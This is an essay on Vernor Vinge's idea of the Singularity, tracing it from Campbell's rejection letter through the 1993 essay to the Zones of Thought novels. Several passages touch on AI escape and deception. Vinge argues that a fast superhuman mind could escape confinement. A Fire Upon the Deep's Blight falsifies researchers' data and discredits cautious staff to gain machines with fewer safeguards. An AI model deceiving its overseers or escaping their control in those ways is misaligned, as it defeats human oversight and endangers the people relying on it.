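# Vernor Vinge on characters smarter than their author: Campbell's rejection, the Singularity essay and the Zones of Thought

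## The chimpanzee story and Campbell's rejection letter

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science fiction writer and computer scientist. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, he taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. He won five Hugo Awards, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. Outside fiction he is known mainly for the "Singularity", his name for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones and older models of the future stop working. The idea began with a problem in writing fiction. Vinge wanted a hero with superhuman intelligence, but to write out how such a hero thinks, an author would have to be able to think that way too.

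John W. Campbell (1910–1971), the editor who put this difficulty to Vinge, was a physics graduate who had made his name as a science fiction writer in the 1930s. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr* describes him as the person who did most to shape modern American science fiction. He edited the magazine *Astounding*, which he renamed *Analog* in 1960, from 1937 until his death. Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and A. E. van Vogt wrote for him.

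### "Bookworm, Run!"

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls that this seemed feasible because memory is only the retrieval of information, so hardware ought to be able to help. He calls this intelligence amplification, which means raising the intelligence of a human or an animal, for example by linking its brain to a computer. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, would build a mind in a machine. Vinge later acknowledged that these ideas were already circulating in the 1960s, and credited J. C. R. Licklider, W. Ross Ashby and I. J. Good, three scientists who had written about machines and extending human thought.

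Vinge continued to find intelligence amplification appealing. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, given around the time of his last novel, he called it in many ways the most attractive route to superhuman intelligence, because humans would take part in it directly. People who had not been amplified would find the resulting world unintelligible, but those who had would understand it. The subject is tempting for a novelist because the hero starts out as an ordinary person whom the author understands, and the difficulty of writing someone smarter than the author comes only later in the plot.

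In Vinge's plot, experiments on chimpanzees came before the human trial. When he described it to his younger sister, she said it sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. Vinge therefore wrote the chimpanzee's story first and planned to write the "important" one, with the human hero, after the first had made him famous. Campbell also liked the chimpanzee and eventually bought the story. Vinge's own *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993) lists "Bookworm, Run!" at 14,000 words in *Analog* for March 1966, nine months after "Apartness" appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds*. Of the stories Vinge sold, "Bookworm, Run!" was the first he wrote and the second to be published.

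The story is set in 1984, as Vinge imagined it when he was a teenager in the early 1960s. Norman Simmons is a chimpanzee who can speak because of surgery, and his brain is in constant contact with an optical computer. The computer is somewhere in the Labyrinth, a maze of secret military tunnels under Michigan's Upper Peninsula. William Dunbar, the mathematician who looks after the project, thinks Norman is about as emotionally mature as a nine-year-old human. Norman is bright but lazy, and would rather read science fiction than study history. Then his marks suddenly rise to straight A's.

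Dunbar works out the reason. To program Norman's computer, the scientists had connected it to Files Central, the machine that holds all the United States government's information, and apparently nobody ever cut the connection. Files had been supplying about 10^10 bits a day. Over the following weeks the daily figure rose past 10^12 and then to 10^14. The total, almost 10^15 bits, equals the entire contents of Files Central.

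Much of that material carries the death penalty for unauthorised use, and Norman, who takes the warnings literally, runs for Canada. He crashes a light aircraft in a swamp and hitches a ride to Marquette with a drunken truck driver. There he concludes that the Soviet Union has a hidden spy network in the area, although American intelligence believes the country is too weak for serious espionage. Soldiers fire a gas that removes the will to resist. It works on two Soviet agents in the room but only partly on Norman, because part of his mind is in a computer elsewhere. His escape fails when he gets too far from that computer. Beyond about fifteen miles, the signal delay upsets the coordination between brain and machine, and Vinge shows Norman's thoughts breaking up into stray facts and then strings of digits.

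Vinge narrates much of this from inside Norman's head, and it works, mostly because Norman's advantage over a human is in memory and speed. Dunbar estimates that if Norman saw a car and wondered about its make and year, he would "remember" them within a tenth of a second. An author can find the same fact in a library in an afternoon and put it into Norman's thoughts. The narration is less detailed when Norman outthinks the people hunting him. Details "crystallize into an idea", and he knows "without any specific reason" that the Soviets are stronger than they look. Vinge then adds a few clues about the Soviet leaders that any reader could follow. Norman also has a child's judgement. He tries to pass himself off as a double agent because he has read about heroes who did so, and sees at once that the trick has failed.

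The last scene turns to the human trial that Vinge had meant to write about. Dunbar wants to go ahead. He argues that nobody can now master more than two or three fields, and that without the invention most knowledge will sit in storage and never be connected. Lieutenant General Alvin Pederson, who commands the Labyrinth, wants to suppress the technique. In under six hours, an experimental animal has escaped from the most secure post in America, eluded a large armed force and discovered a spy ring that the professionals had missed, and Pederson thinks its capture was mostly luck. He warns that with a human subject, one bad choice could mean the death or "domestication" of the whole species, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we."

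A telephone call settles the argument. One of the captured agents has revealed under interrogation that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer, and that one of their leaders means to use the technique on himself once it is reliable. Pederson chooses the probable disaster of getting there first over the certain disaster of a dictator with superhuman intelligence. He also notices that this invention, unlike the cheap fusion power that has already wrecked the story's economy, increases the capacity to invent. The story ends before any human has been connected to a computer, with Pederson thinking that the world will soon be "unimaginably different".

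### The rejection

Vinge described the rejection in an afterword published in the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and again in the 2001 volume. He never wrote the follow-up with a human hero, which he had thought of as the important story. He once tried "something similar", and Campbell returned it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge doesn't give the rejected piece's title, date or plot.

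The order of events is uncertain too. The afterword suggests that the rejection came after the chimpanzee story, and the introduction in the 2001 volume mentions no earlier manuscript about the human hero, only the plot that Vinge described to his sister. But "once" could refer to any year, and Vinge calls "Bookworm, Run!" the first story he wrote "(that sold)", so he may have written an earlier one that didn't sell.

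Retellings usually leave this out. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science fiction newsgroup, says Campbell rejected Vinge's sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" and quotes the letter as "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else." The wording is slightly off, but the larger error is the word "sequel", since the afterword states that Vinge never wrote one.

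The letter is known only from Vinge's quotation of its two famous opening sentences, which he gave from memory or perhaps from a copy he kept. The Rivera Library's description of the *Vernor Vinge papers*, held at the University of California, Riverside, dates the single box to 1984–2011, which begins two decades too late to cover the letter. A copy might exist in Campbell's correspondence. Two volumes of his letters are in print, the second confined to Asimov and van Vogt, and Temple University in Philadelphia holds a collection that Rawdon (2023) catalogued in *John W. Campbell, Jr., Contracts and Correspondence*.

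There is good evidence, however, that they are what Campbell would have said. Alexei Panshin quotes two other letters on the subject in *Man Beyond Man*, a chapter of a history of the genre. Around the end of 1939, van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel told from a superhuman's point of view, and Campbell replied that this was impossible. About twenty-five years later, Campbell recalled the exchange in a letter to the writer E. E. Smith: "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint", unless you are one yourself. Van Vogt got round the objection by making his hero a hunted, ignorant boy of nine, and Campbell was delighted. In a letter to Clifford Simak, another of his authors, Campbell made this a general rule. He wrote that a superhuman child must pass through a stage at which it is only the equal of an adult human. The author can win the reader's sympathy then and rely on it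 later, when the character is beyond comprehension.

Panshin dates the letter to Smith to the mid-1960s, close to when Campbell was dealing with Vinge. In it, Campbell admitted that van Vogt had "proved me 100% wrong". "Neither can anyone else" is therefore stronger than what Campbell believed about superhuman characters in general. It makes sense if he meant only stories in which a grown superhuman thinks at full power in front of the reader. Presumably Vinge had sent him one.

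### What the argument rules out

Vinge took the letter as a practical lesson. In the afterword he advises writers to keep their superhumans offstage, though he gives no example of this, or to show them when their minds are accessible. They can be children, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as in Campbell's own story "The Idealists". Vinge adds that the superhuman may be senile, as in one episode of the television comedy *Quark*, a possibility he says Campbell never mentioned. This remark suggests that the other ideas came from Campbell, and the one about children does match his advice to Simak.

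Childhood and senility lower the character's intelligence to a level the author can write. Disguise leaves the intelligence intact, but a superhuman passing for an ordinary person says and does ordinary things for most of the story. Norman Simmons, with his nine-year-old's emotions and his copy of *Tarzan of the Apes*, is already partly an example of the childhood device.

Neither Campbell nor Vinge set out the reasoning behind the lesson in full. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

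1. A convincing inside view of a thinker has to contain the thinking: which possibilities the character considers, what follows from each, and why one is best.
2. If the character is superhuman, some of that thinking must be better than anything the ablest human could produce.
3. Everything on the page comes from the author, who is human.
4. So the thinking on the page is at best human thinking. The author can announce that it belongs to a superior mind, but cannot show it.

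The argument depends mostly on its second step, which holds only for a mind that is better at reasoning itself. It does not hold for a character who has only perfect recall and great speed, because an author with a library and several months can reconstruct what that character does in an instant. The size of the gap matters too. In his letter to Simak, Campbell assumes a final stage at which the superhuman is permanently out of reach. Panshin argues that van Vogt saw superiority as relative, a rising curve with no final stage, and on that view an author could follow a character some distance up the curve before losing touch. The argument gives no figure for how far. It is strongest when the gap is very large, and then it applies to readers as much as to writers, since a page of superhuman reasoning would be wasted on people unable to follow it.

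None of the steps concerns a superhuman's effects on the world, which an author can describe without being able to invent the brilliant plan behind them. The reader can then judge the superhuman's mind by how surprised and helpless everyone else is. "Bookworm, Run!" already uses this method in Pederson's scenes. The general asks Files Central where Norman's computer is and learns that the coordinates are "not On File", because Norman has erased them. Neither Pederson nor the reader sees Norman decide to do it. In the afterword, Vinge applied the same difficulty to real history, which he wrote would reach "a kind of singularity" once greater intelligences existed. The difficulty is worse for a forecaster, who can't make up the results as a novelist can.

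## From a writer's problem to "the Singularity", 1982–1993

Campbell's letter was about what an author could write. By 1982 Vinge was making the broader claim that nobody can foresee a future in which superhuman minds do the inventing. He first used the word "singularity" for this idea that year, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that this was AAAI-82, which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held at Carnegie Mellon University. He recalled in Lightspeed that Marvin Minsky, a famous AI researcher, was there, along with the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan.

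Those interviews date from two and three decades after the panel, so Vinge's exact words there are uncertain. He remembered saying that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He gave the reason in a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*: "the creative impetus would not be from us."

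That reason connects the novelist's problem to the forecaster's. Forecasting technology partly means forecasting what inventors will think of. A forecaster may guess badly about human inventors, but a human could at least have had their ideas. Once the inventors are superhuman, the forecaster has to do the thinking that Campbell said no author could write. The larger claim also assumes that superhuman minds will exist and will direct events, which a story can simply stipulate. Vinge argued for both assumptions at length in 1993.

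### The *Omni* column

Vinge first published the claim in January 1983, in an opinion column of about 900 words in the popular science magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, Vinge calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives no earlier citation for "singularity" in this sense.

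Vinge thought the prospect already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would stay intelligible. The war sets technology back, so nobody builds the superhuman minds and the characters a few centuries from now are still people. Vinge's limit therefore depends on when superhuman minds arrive, not on a fixed number of years, and an author cannot describe even a near future that they run.

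### What the metaphor means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, and is undefined at zero. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry connects this with the black hole, where, according to theory, the entire mass is packed into a point and the calculated gravity heads towards infinity. Physicists generally take such a result to mean that the theory no longer applies. There was a precedent in classical physics, which implied that an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards. Physicists solved that problem with a new theory, quantum mechanics.

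In 1998 Vinge explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model stops working and a more complicated description has to replace it. He also had in mind how little information can come out of a black hole. He told Lightspeed that this comparison probably came to him while he was speaking on the 1982 panel, and that the world after superhuman intelligence would be a social or technological example of the same thing. In general relativity, an outside observer can learn a settled black hole's mass, electric charge and spin, and nothing else about what fell in.

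He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded in 1998 that the name wrongly suggests it. The misreading is understandable. If the first superhuman machine took ten years to design a better one, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, the series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … would add up to 20, so on paper an unlimited number of generations would fit into twenty years. Real machines would run into physical limits first, but Vinge's claim only needs the series to continue until the machines are beyond human understanding. In 1993 he called the process an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

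Vinge's favourite illustration compared Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, he told Lightspeed, someone could explain the modern world to him and he would catch up in a day or two. Nobody could explain it to a goldfish, because a goldfish lacks the kind of mind that could use the facts. People could understand the unexpected consequences of earlier inventions once they had happened. Vinge's claim is that after the Singularity, even a full explanation wouldn't help. The comparison clarifies the claim but gives no evidence that humans would be in the goldfish's position, and critics later attacked it on that point.

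### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge set out his full case at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
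- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since success on any one would be enough. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mostly because of that trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

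Natural selection tests each solution on living animals. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to open a similar gap between themselves and humans. These machines could also design still more intelligent machines, on an even shorter timescale. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

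He concluded from this that "our models must be discarded". Models of technological progress describe what human inventors have done at human speed, so they give little guidance once something else does the inventing.

Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect, because writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about everything technology may do. They increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Olaf Stapledon, the British author of *Star Maker*, had been able to set his grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within a short time. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a time after humans, and by 1993 Vinge thought the same of interplanetary ones. He told Blaschke that he liked stories on Stapledon's scale, and that it was sad that such futures now looked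 post-human when neither he nor his audience was.

The wall is evidence of what careful writers found when they tried to extrapolate. It doesn't show that they were right about the future, since they may all have shared the same assumption about intelligence. Vinge did name some signs that others could use to check whether the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and radical ideas would spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea could take decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that this might only be his imagination failing with age.

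Vinge also acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware performance might then level off before anything "woke up", and the result would be a golden age but also an end of progress.

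*Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with notes that Vinge had added in 2003, includes what he considered a stronger objection. People might build powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. To double that limit, engineers would have to square the hardware's effectiveness, for example from a million units to a million million. There would then be no wall, because people would still be doing the inventing. Even so, Vinge wrote in the same notes that his 2005–2030 range still seemed reasonable.

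### Weak and strong superhumanity

Much of the argument so far is about speed, but speed alone can't make a future unintelligible. Vinge distinguished speed from quality of thought when he argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to find a way out, because a year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds on the masters' clocks. Vinge called such a mind, human in quality but very fast, "weakly superhuman".

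"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like, but he illustrated the gap by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours but would still produce only a dog's thoughts. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

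A weakly superhuman mind would upset forecasts. If it did a thousand years' worth of research overnight, nobody could say beforehand what it would find. But a human could have taken every step, so a person with enough time could follow any part of the work afterwards. People would be in Twain's position, though they would need far longer than a day or two to catch up. Norman Simmons's advantage in "Bookworm, Run!" was mostly of this sort. Only strong superhumanity puts people in the goldfish's position and so supports the wall as Vinge describes it.

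Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity come from considering the strong kind. His own guesses were about the nature of the self. Strongly superhuman beings would exchange information at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit a problem. So even in Vinge's account the wall is not perfectly opaque, since he can name a few general properties of the minds beyond it, though not what they would think or do.

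### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge credited two predecessors. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam was paraphrasing, so nobody can tell whether von Neumann intended the technical sense.

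Von Neumann therefore had both the word and the idea of a break in history before Vinge. But to Vinge, von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress as the cause, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge added that progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen unless something becomes smarter than humans.

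I. J. Good, a British statistician, had supplied that cause in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

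Vinge's version was new in that it combined Good's cause with a break in understanding like von Neumann's, and explained why the first leads to the second. Vinge himself claimed less. He told Lightspeed that the idea of an incomprehensible future was probably already in circulation in 1982, and that his only special contribution on the panel was the term "singularity".

### Where "event horizon" comes from

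Many later writers also attribute the phrase "event horizon" to the 1993 essay. *FAI FAQ draft*, an online explanation of the Singularity, puts it in quotation marks and credits it to the essay. One reader objected in the comments that the essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes, and asked whether the comparison came from another of Vinge's works. The black hole comes from his *Omni* column.

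Stewart Brand, not Vinge, wrote the phrase "event horizon" that is attached to the essay. Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, first came across the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and asked him for an article on it while guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge revised his symposium paper for the Winter 1993 issue. The printing of Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, opens with an introduction in which Brand wonders whether humanity is approaching "a metaphorical 'event horizon' beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". The phrase appears in neither Vinge's text below it nor the VISION-21 version.

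The VISION-21 version does contain one image from physics, which Vinge left out of the magazine version. He compared the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, which moves closer as the speed passes a critical value. A blunt object moving just faster than sound has a shock wave far in front of it, and the wave gets closer as the object speeds up. Pressure and density jump by a finite amount across the wave, so the image conveys a sudden break without suggesting infinity.

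An event horizon and a singularity are different parts of a black hole. The horizon is the boundary from behind which no signal can reach the outside. General relativity still applies there, and a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at that moment. The theory breaks down at the singularity, deep inside. Of Vinge's two meanings, the failed model therefore fits the singularity, and the shortage of information fits the horizon.

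The singularity fits Vinge's main claim better than the event horizon does. No signals reach us from any future, so every future is behind a horizon in that sense, yet people still forecast by using models. Vinge argued that superhuman minds would make those models fail. In the *Omni* column, too, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and didn't mention its edge.

The horizon does convey more accurately his view that the limit depends on where the observer stands. A traveller who falls through a horizon can see what is inside but can't report it to anyone outside. Vinge thought amplified humans would understand the later world, which would put them in the traveller's position. According to Lightspeed, a friend of his in robotics meant to be one of them. Vinge also accepted the comparison when his interviewer brought up the event horizon in 2008. Orban records him replying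 that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

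## How the fiction works around the limit

After Campbell's letter, Vinge kept writing about minds greater than those around them, and each time he had to decide how much of such a mind to show. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on a personal blog, treats his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), as his return to the subject of the rejected story. He expanded the novel in 1987 as *Tatja Grimm's World*. Its heroine, Tatja Grimm, comes from a barbarian region of a planet whose human settlers lost their technology long ago. They have changed so little since then that one fantasy magazine has appeared for over 700 years. This setting avoids most of the difficulty because Tatja only has to outthink people who know far less than Vinge did, so he could give her familiar ideas from Earth that were new on her planet.

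In "Original Sin" (1972), Vinge conveyed advanced technology through hints. The aliens in the story live for about two years, yet they have reached a twentieth-century level of technology in less than fifty years. The human visitors are much further ahead, and carry a device that looks like a pile of sparkling cloth. When they fold and finger it, things happen. One of them explains that a run of bad luck will tell him the human authorities have detected him using it. In *Singularity: Vernor Vinge*, a survey of the fiction for a New England fan association, Mark L. Olson admires how Vinge makes the scale of this technology obvious "without having to do the impossible job of describing it".

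"True Names" (1981) comes closer to a superhuman point of view. Mr. Slippery belongs to a group of hackers who meet in a fantasy world on the computer network, which they enter through a limited direct link to the brain. He and an ally discover that an artificial intelligence called the Mailman is close to taking over the network and, with it, the world. To fight it, they take control of more and more of the network, which makes them superhuman for a while. After they win, they have to find a way to give up the power without exposing themselves to the government. As in "Bookworm, Run!", the characters mainly gain the ability to perceive and control more at once, and the ending returns the hackers to a level of ability Vinge could write about.

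*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not depict the Singularity. Its characters use "bobbles", impenetrable spheres inside which time stops, to skip forward into the future. About fifty million years from now, the last humans gather to rebuild the species. They had all gone into stasis by the early twenty-third century, and emerged to find Earth's cities empty and nobody left to explain why. The characters argue over whether humanity changed into something that no longer needed Earth, or whether war or an alien attack destroyed it. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, Vinge seems to favour the first explanation, which two of the characters support, but he never confirms it.

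Vinge shows how fast things were changing just before the gap. One group of slightly superhuman people learns to distil antimatter directly from the sun and to build a time machine. Two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds such projects boring. The main plot is a murder mystery. Someone sabotages the machines so that Marta Korolev, one of the leaders, stays outside the bobbles when everyone else jumps forward in time, and she dies alone before they come out. This gives readers a crime on a human scale to follow, while the disappearance of the human race remains unsolved.

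### The four Zones

Bobbles can carry people past the Singularity, but they find nothing superhuman on the other side. Vinge wanted a universe in which humans and superhuman minds existed at the same time. He worked out most of it before writing the novella "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88. The novella, as Brown (2017) recounts in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, is about a colony of people from the American Great Lakes region on a planet just inside a part of the galaxy where nothing travels faster than light. Traders from outside that part of the galaxy arrive and offer advanced technology in exchange for human cultural artefacts. Vinge developed the same setting in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which the galaxy has four "Zones of Thought".

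Even human-level intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths, at the centre of the galaxy. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a trader named Pham Nuwen remembers joining a fleet that headed for the galactic core because its captain expected to find older civilisations there. The ships lost contact one by one, some after computer failures and others after gross incompetence by their crews. Pham thinks the last survivors had an IQ of about 60, and he remembers tinkering with the life-support system, which is probably what killed them.

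Earth is in the next region out, the Slow Zone. Human intelligence is possible there, but superhuman intelligence and travel faster than light are not. Olson writes that nobody can build an artificial intelligence in the Slow Zone. In Vinge's working notes, a machine of human intelligence is possible there in theory, but building one from scratch would take more computing time than most civilisations there have before they collapse.

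In the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light, from about one light-year a day at the bottom to about twenty an hour in the middle. Computers and other automation also work better the higher one goes. The SF Encyclopedia places superhuman artificial intelligence in this zone, but Vinge told Lightspeed that it was impossible there, and his characters know they would have to go higher to build a truly superhuman mind.

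The Transcend begins about forty thousand light-years from the galactic centre. Superhuman minds can exist there, and the inhabitants of the Beyond call them Powers. A Power cannot enter the lower zones itself, but it can send ships, messages, and devices designed to work there. Civilisations often migrate upwards until they become Powers or fall victim to one.

Vinge explains little of the physics. The zones roughly follow the distribution of mass in the galaxy, and they can shift. In one working note he asked whether he had made the connection between faster-than-light travel and intelligence plausible enough, and a test reader answered that he had not yet. Olson finds a hint in the later *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) that the limit on computation causes the limit on travel. Clute, in his introduction to a 2020 edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, points to a precedent in Poul Anderson's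 *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been dulling every mind on Earth.

### Distance in place of time

Vinge told Lightspeed that he created the zones to try to get around the limits that the Singularity seemed to impose on science fiction writers. He made what he called "a magical assumption", that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. He added the other zones as an extra, and they let him put several kinds of science fiction into one universe. Without them, he said, he could have done this only by moving forward in time, as better technology made new things possible.

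The 1993 essay put interstellar civilisations too late in history for human characters. In the zones, each stage of progress has a place instead of a date. A species in the Slow Zone reaches the zone's limits within a few thousand years of its first rapid advances and can advance no further without leaving. Human characters can therefore live for thousands of years beside a region full of Powers, visit its edge and come back.

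Vinge described the zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". In *A Fire Upon the Deep* he adjusts the restriction by moving the characters. As their starship flees downwards from a hostile Power, the ship's automation becomes less reliable. The forces chasing it lose abilities too, so a contest that would last an instant in the Transcend becomes a months-long pursuit that humans might conceivably win.

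The Zones also offer an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations if the galaxy has had time to produce many. In Vinge's universe the most advanced civilisations are far out in the Transcend, and people on Earth, in the Slow Zone, know nothing about them. He told Blaschke that the paradox, a mystery about distant space, was almost "the dual" of the Singularity, a mystery about the near future.

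Critics have generally thought the device worth its implausibility. *A Finite Future* (2011), an article on Tor's website, calls the Singularity "completely kooky" but credits Vinge's belief in it with producing one of the best settings in science fiction. The article compares this to the way strict verse forms led Frost and Keats to some of their best lines. Clute thinks that of the writers reviving space opera around that time, only Vinge designed a galaxy "truly fit for stories to be told within".

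Other writers had the same problem. Vinge told Blaschke that in much hard science fiction one can spot how the author keeps the background intelligible. Either the superhuman minds have not arrived, or something keeps them offstage or constrains them. He admired Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as an exception. It follows events through the Singularity from the 2010s to the 2070s, though Vinge recalled Stross saying that by the last decade it was no longer a serious picture of what such a world would be like.

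### Powers on the page

In the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge (1992) admits the difficulty: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, have set up a laboratory in the Transcend to explore an archive lost for five billion years. They follow its instructions for building computers and programs, and the laboratory's network becomes superhuman almost without their noticing. The result is the Blight, a Power that some earlier enemy had destroyed.

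At first Vinge describes the Blight through two copies of the researchers' minds, which are hiding in the network. They can tell the reader that it is greater than anything humans could imagine, but they see only its shadow. Then the narration moves inside the Blight. In the annotated edition Vinge prepared for electronic publication in 1993, a working note at that point reads "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV", followed by "too bad!"

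The reader follows the Blight's thoughts as two ships take off from the laboratory. While checking the humans' databases, it finds a record of a data container loaded onto one of the ships a hundred hours earlier, and suspects that the container holds something dangerous to it. It has no weapon that could reach the ship, so it shines a communications laser at a hull sensor that the ship's software cannot ignore, and uses a flaw it planted earlier to get its own programs aboard. They arrive too late to stop the engines safely, and the ship explodes. The Blight barely notices the second ship, which escapes.

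The reader can follow every step of this, and a good human hacker with a few weeks to prepare might have thought of it. The Blight does it in about three seconds, so the reader mostly sees speed, which would be weak superhumanity in the terms of the 1993 essay. Vinge also calls the Blight "the newborn" throughout, a version of Campbell's advice to show a superhuman as a child. He writes only briefly about thoughts that might differ in kind from a human's. The Blight changes more in five or ten seconds than human civilisation does in ten thousand years, but he describes none of the designs behind it. He names the Blight's feelings in single words such as "Elation" and "Horror", after warning that they are both more and less than a human's.

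The Blight has to work out later that it was tricked and that the second ship matters. Vinge worried that readers would notice that no scene showed this, then decided in a note that the realisation had happened "off stage".

For most of the novel, other characters report what the Blight does. Officials on Straum begin to behave as if someone else were controlling their bodies. Civilisations fall under its control, and their neighbours exchange theories, many of them wrong, on a galactic message network called the Known Net. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, reconstructs the disaster at the laboratory from a hundred similar cases. The new mind would have falsified the researchers' data, made the cautious ones look incompetent and invented emergencies that called for more powerful machines with fewer safeguards. She knows the kind of plan such a mind would use, but not the details.

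Old One is a friendlier Power. Its name is a joke, because it is eleven years old and few Powers keep communicating with lesser beings for more than ten. The reader first learns of it as a difficult customer of Relay, the communications centre where Ravna works. It has been buying nearly 5 per cent of Relay's capacity, and one night it takes more than 60 per cent. Vinge reports this through a complaint from one of Relay's competitors, which has no idea what the Power is doing.

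That same night Ravna goes out with Pham Nuwen, whom Relay has apparently revived from his frozen body. As Brown explains, she then learns that Old One has been using Pham as something like a human computer terminal, through which it can talk to her directly. This lets Vinge write conversations with a superhuman character while showing only as much of it as a human being can express.

Vinge recalls in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that he came to this idea late. In his first draft, Ravna was a secret agent who worked with an alien called Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. He had written as far as the destruction of Relay when he decided that the plot was too weak. He replaced the alien with Pham, who gave him a direct witness to the Slow Zone, the Depths and "the nature of the Powers", as well as a romance he felt able to describe.

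When the Blight destroys Old One, the dying Power forces part of itself into Pham. SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep* defines the result, "godshatter", as the knowledge that a dying Power downloads into a lesser being. Hours in a trance may give Pham an instant of thought at a Power's level, which he does not remember afterwards. Vinge can therefore use Pham as a major character without supplying a Power's reasoning, because Pham does not have it either. The reader sees his decisions and their consequences. Godshatter makes him so suspicious of the two aliens who own the ship that he booby-traps its systems, and the resulting fire nearly kills everyone aboard.

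Pham is looking for Countermeasure, a device that can defeat the Blight. It escaped on the second ship, which has landed on the planet of the Tines, doglike creatures that think in packs. Countermeasure was made in the Transcend to work at the bottom of the Beyond, and it is not conscious. It looks like mould on the ship's walls until Pham reaches it, when it grows into a shifting froth of light and enters his chest.

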